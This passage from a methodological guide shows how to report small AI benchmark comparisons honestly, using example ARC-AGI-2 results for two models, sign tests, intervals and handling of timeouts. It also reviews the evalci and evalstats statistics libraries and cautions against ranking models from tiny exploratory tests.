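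> Model R solved 26 of 40 ARC-AGI-2 tasks (65.0%, standard error 7.5 points) and Model G solved 12 (30.0%, standard error 7.2 points). R alone solved 16 tasks, G alone solved two, both solved ten and neither solved 12 (exact sign test, *p* = 0.001; correlation 0.25). Under these settings, R is better than G at tasks of this kind, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The difference is 35.0 points (standard error 9.0), with an approximate 95% interval of 17 to 53. The tasks are a simple random draw from the 120 public tasks, with seed 417. The task list and analysis plan went online on 2 November, before the first call. Under the plan, the number of tasks was fixed at 40 and results could not be compared until both models had finished. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of finding a 22-point gap, assuming a paired variance of 0.25. Both models received the grids as text, had no tools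 and made two attempts at each of the 56 test inputs. A task counts as solved only if at least one attempt was right for every test input. R ran at high effort with a limit of 100,000 output tokens per call, and G has no reasoning phase. Each model went through the tasks once, on 3 November, and returned every answer, though three of R's calls timed out and had to be retried. R cost $235 and G cost $9 at list prices, so the comparison is equal in attempts but not in spending. The attached file gives the model versions, harness code, task identifiers, answers and token counts.

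If the gap had been unclear, the opening paragraph might have read:

> Model R solved 20 of 40 tasks and Model G solved 15. R solved ten tasks that G did not, and G solved five that R did not (exact sign test, *p* = 0.30). The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6-point lead for G to a 31-point lead for R, so this result does not establish which model is better or show that they are equally good.

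For an unfinished run, the opening has to give the bounds before any percentage of the returned answers:

> Model R answered 33 of 40 tasks and solved 24. It timed out three times on each of the other seven. R's score on all 40 tasks would therefore have been between 60% and 78%. Model G answered all 40 and solved 12 (30%). If R's missing answers count as failures, R alone solved 14 tasks and G alone solved two (exact sign test, *p* = 0.004). R therefore leads by at least 30 percentage points on these tasks.

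If the worst-case test had not been significant, the report should have given the bounds and declared no winner. R's 73% covers only the tasks for which it returned answers, so it is not comparable with G's 30%, which covers all 40 tasks.

### What evalci computes

Software can calculate most of the statistics in such a report. The evalci library, which Chandrahas released in July 2026, reads a table with one row per task and model, containing the task's identifier, the model's name and the score. A single command compares two models and prints the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of tasks. The library can also calculate Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, handle clustered results, correct for multiple comparisons and estimate how many tasks a test needs.

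The library's default test, the paired permutation test, suits small task sets. It randomly swaps the two models' results on each task and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. When every result is either right or wrong, this gives the same p-value as the exact sign test, apart from small simulation error. The library also offers the sign test, under the name McNemar, and uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks.

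The intervals evalci gives for the difference between models are less reliable on a few dozen tasks because they come from a bootstrap, which Arawjo advises against below 100 items. The quick version of its sample-size calculation also doesn't account for pairing, so it usually overestimates how many tasks a paired comparison needs. A slower simulation can account for tasks that are hard for both models.

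Arawjo's own package, evalstats, chooses a method based on the sample size and score type, and reports no statistics below 15 items. Neither package can correct a biased subset or detect that two models ran at different effort levels, so the researcher still has to supply the other disclosures.

### Small tests without statistics

Many researchers run a handful of tasks to see what happens, and a power calculation for each of these trials would waste time. Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests an exploratory set of two to five items, then small runs to catch bugs before the full one. Arviv and colleagues also accept that a rough estimate that takes few resources may be enough for debugging.

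The objection is right that small tests can be useful. One example is enough to show that a harness garbles large grids or that a model can solve a certain kind of puzzle. A researcher may learn more about why a model fails from reading five transcripts than from a score on 100 tasks.

But calling a small test exploratory does not justify using it to rank models. With five tasks, no result can reach significance under the exact sign test. Reporting only the best of several prompts also inflates the score. If a team tries eight equally good prompts on the same ten tasks, the best score will be about 16 points too high on average, assuming a paired variance of 0.25. The team can use that result to decide what to test next, but it needs fresh tasks to find out whether the winning prompt is better.

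One sentence is enough to report an exploratory test honestly, such as "R solved four of these five tasks and G solved one." It needs no interval because it describes only those five tasks. Reporting the same results as "R scored 80% and G scored 20%" encourages readers to generalise from them.
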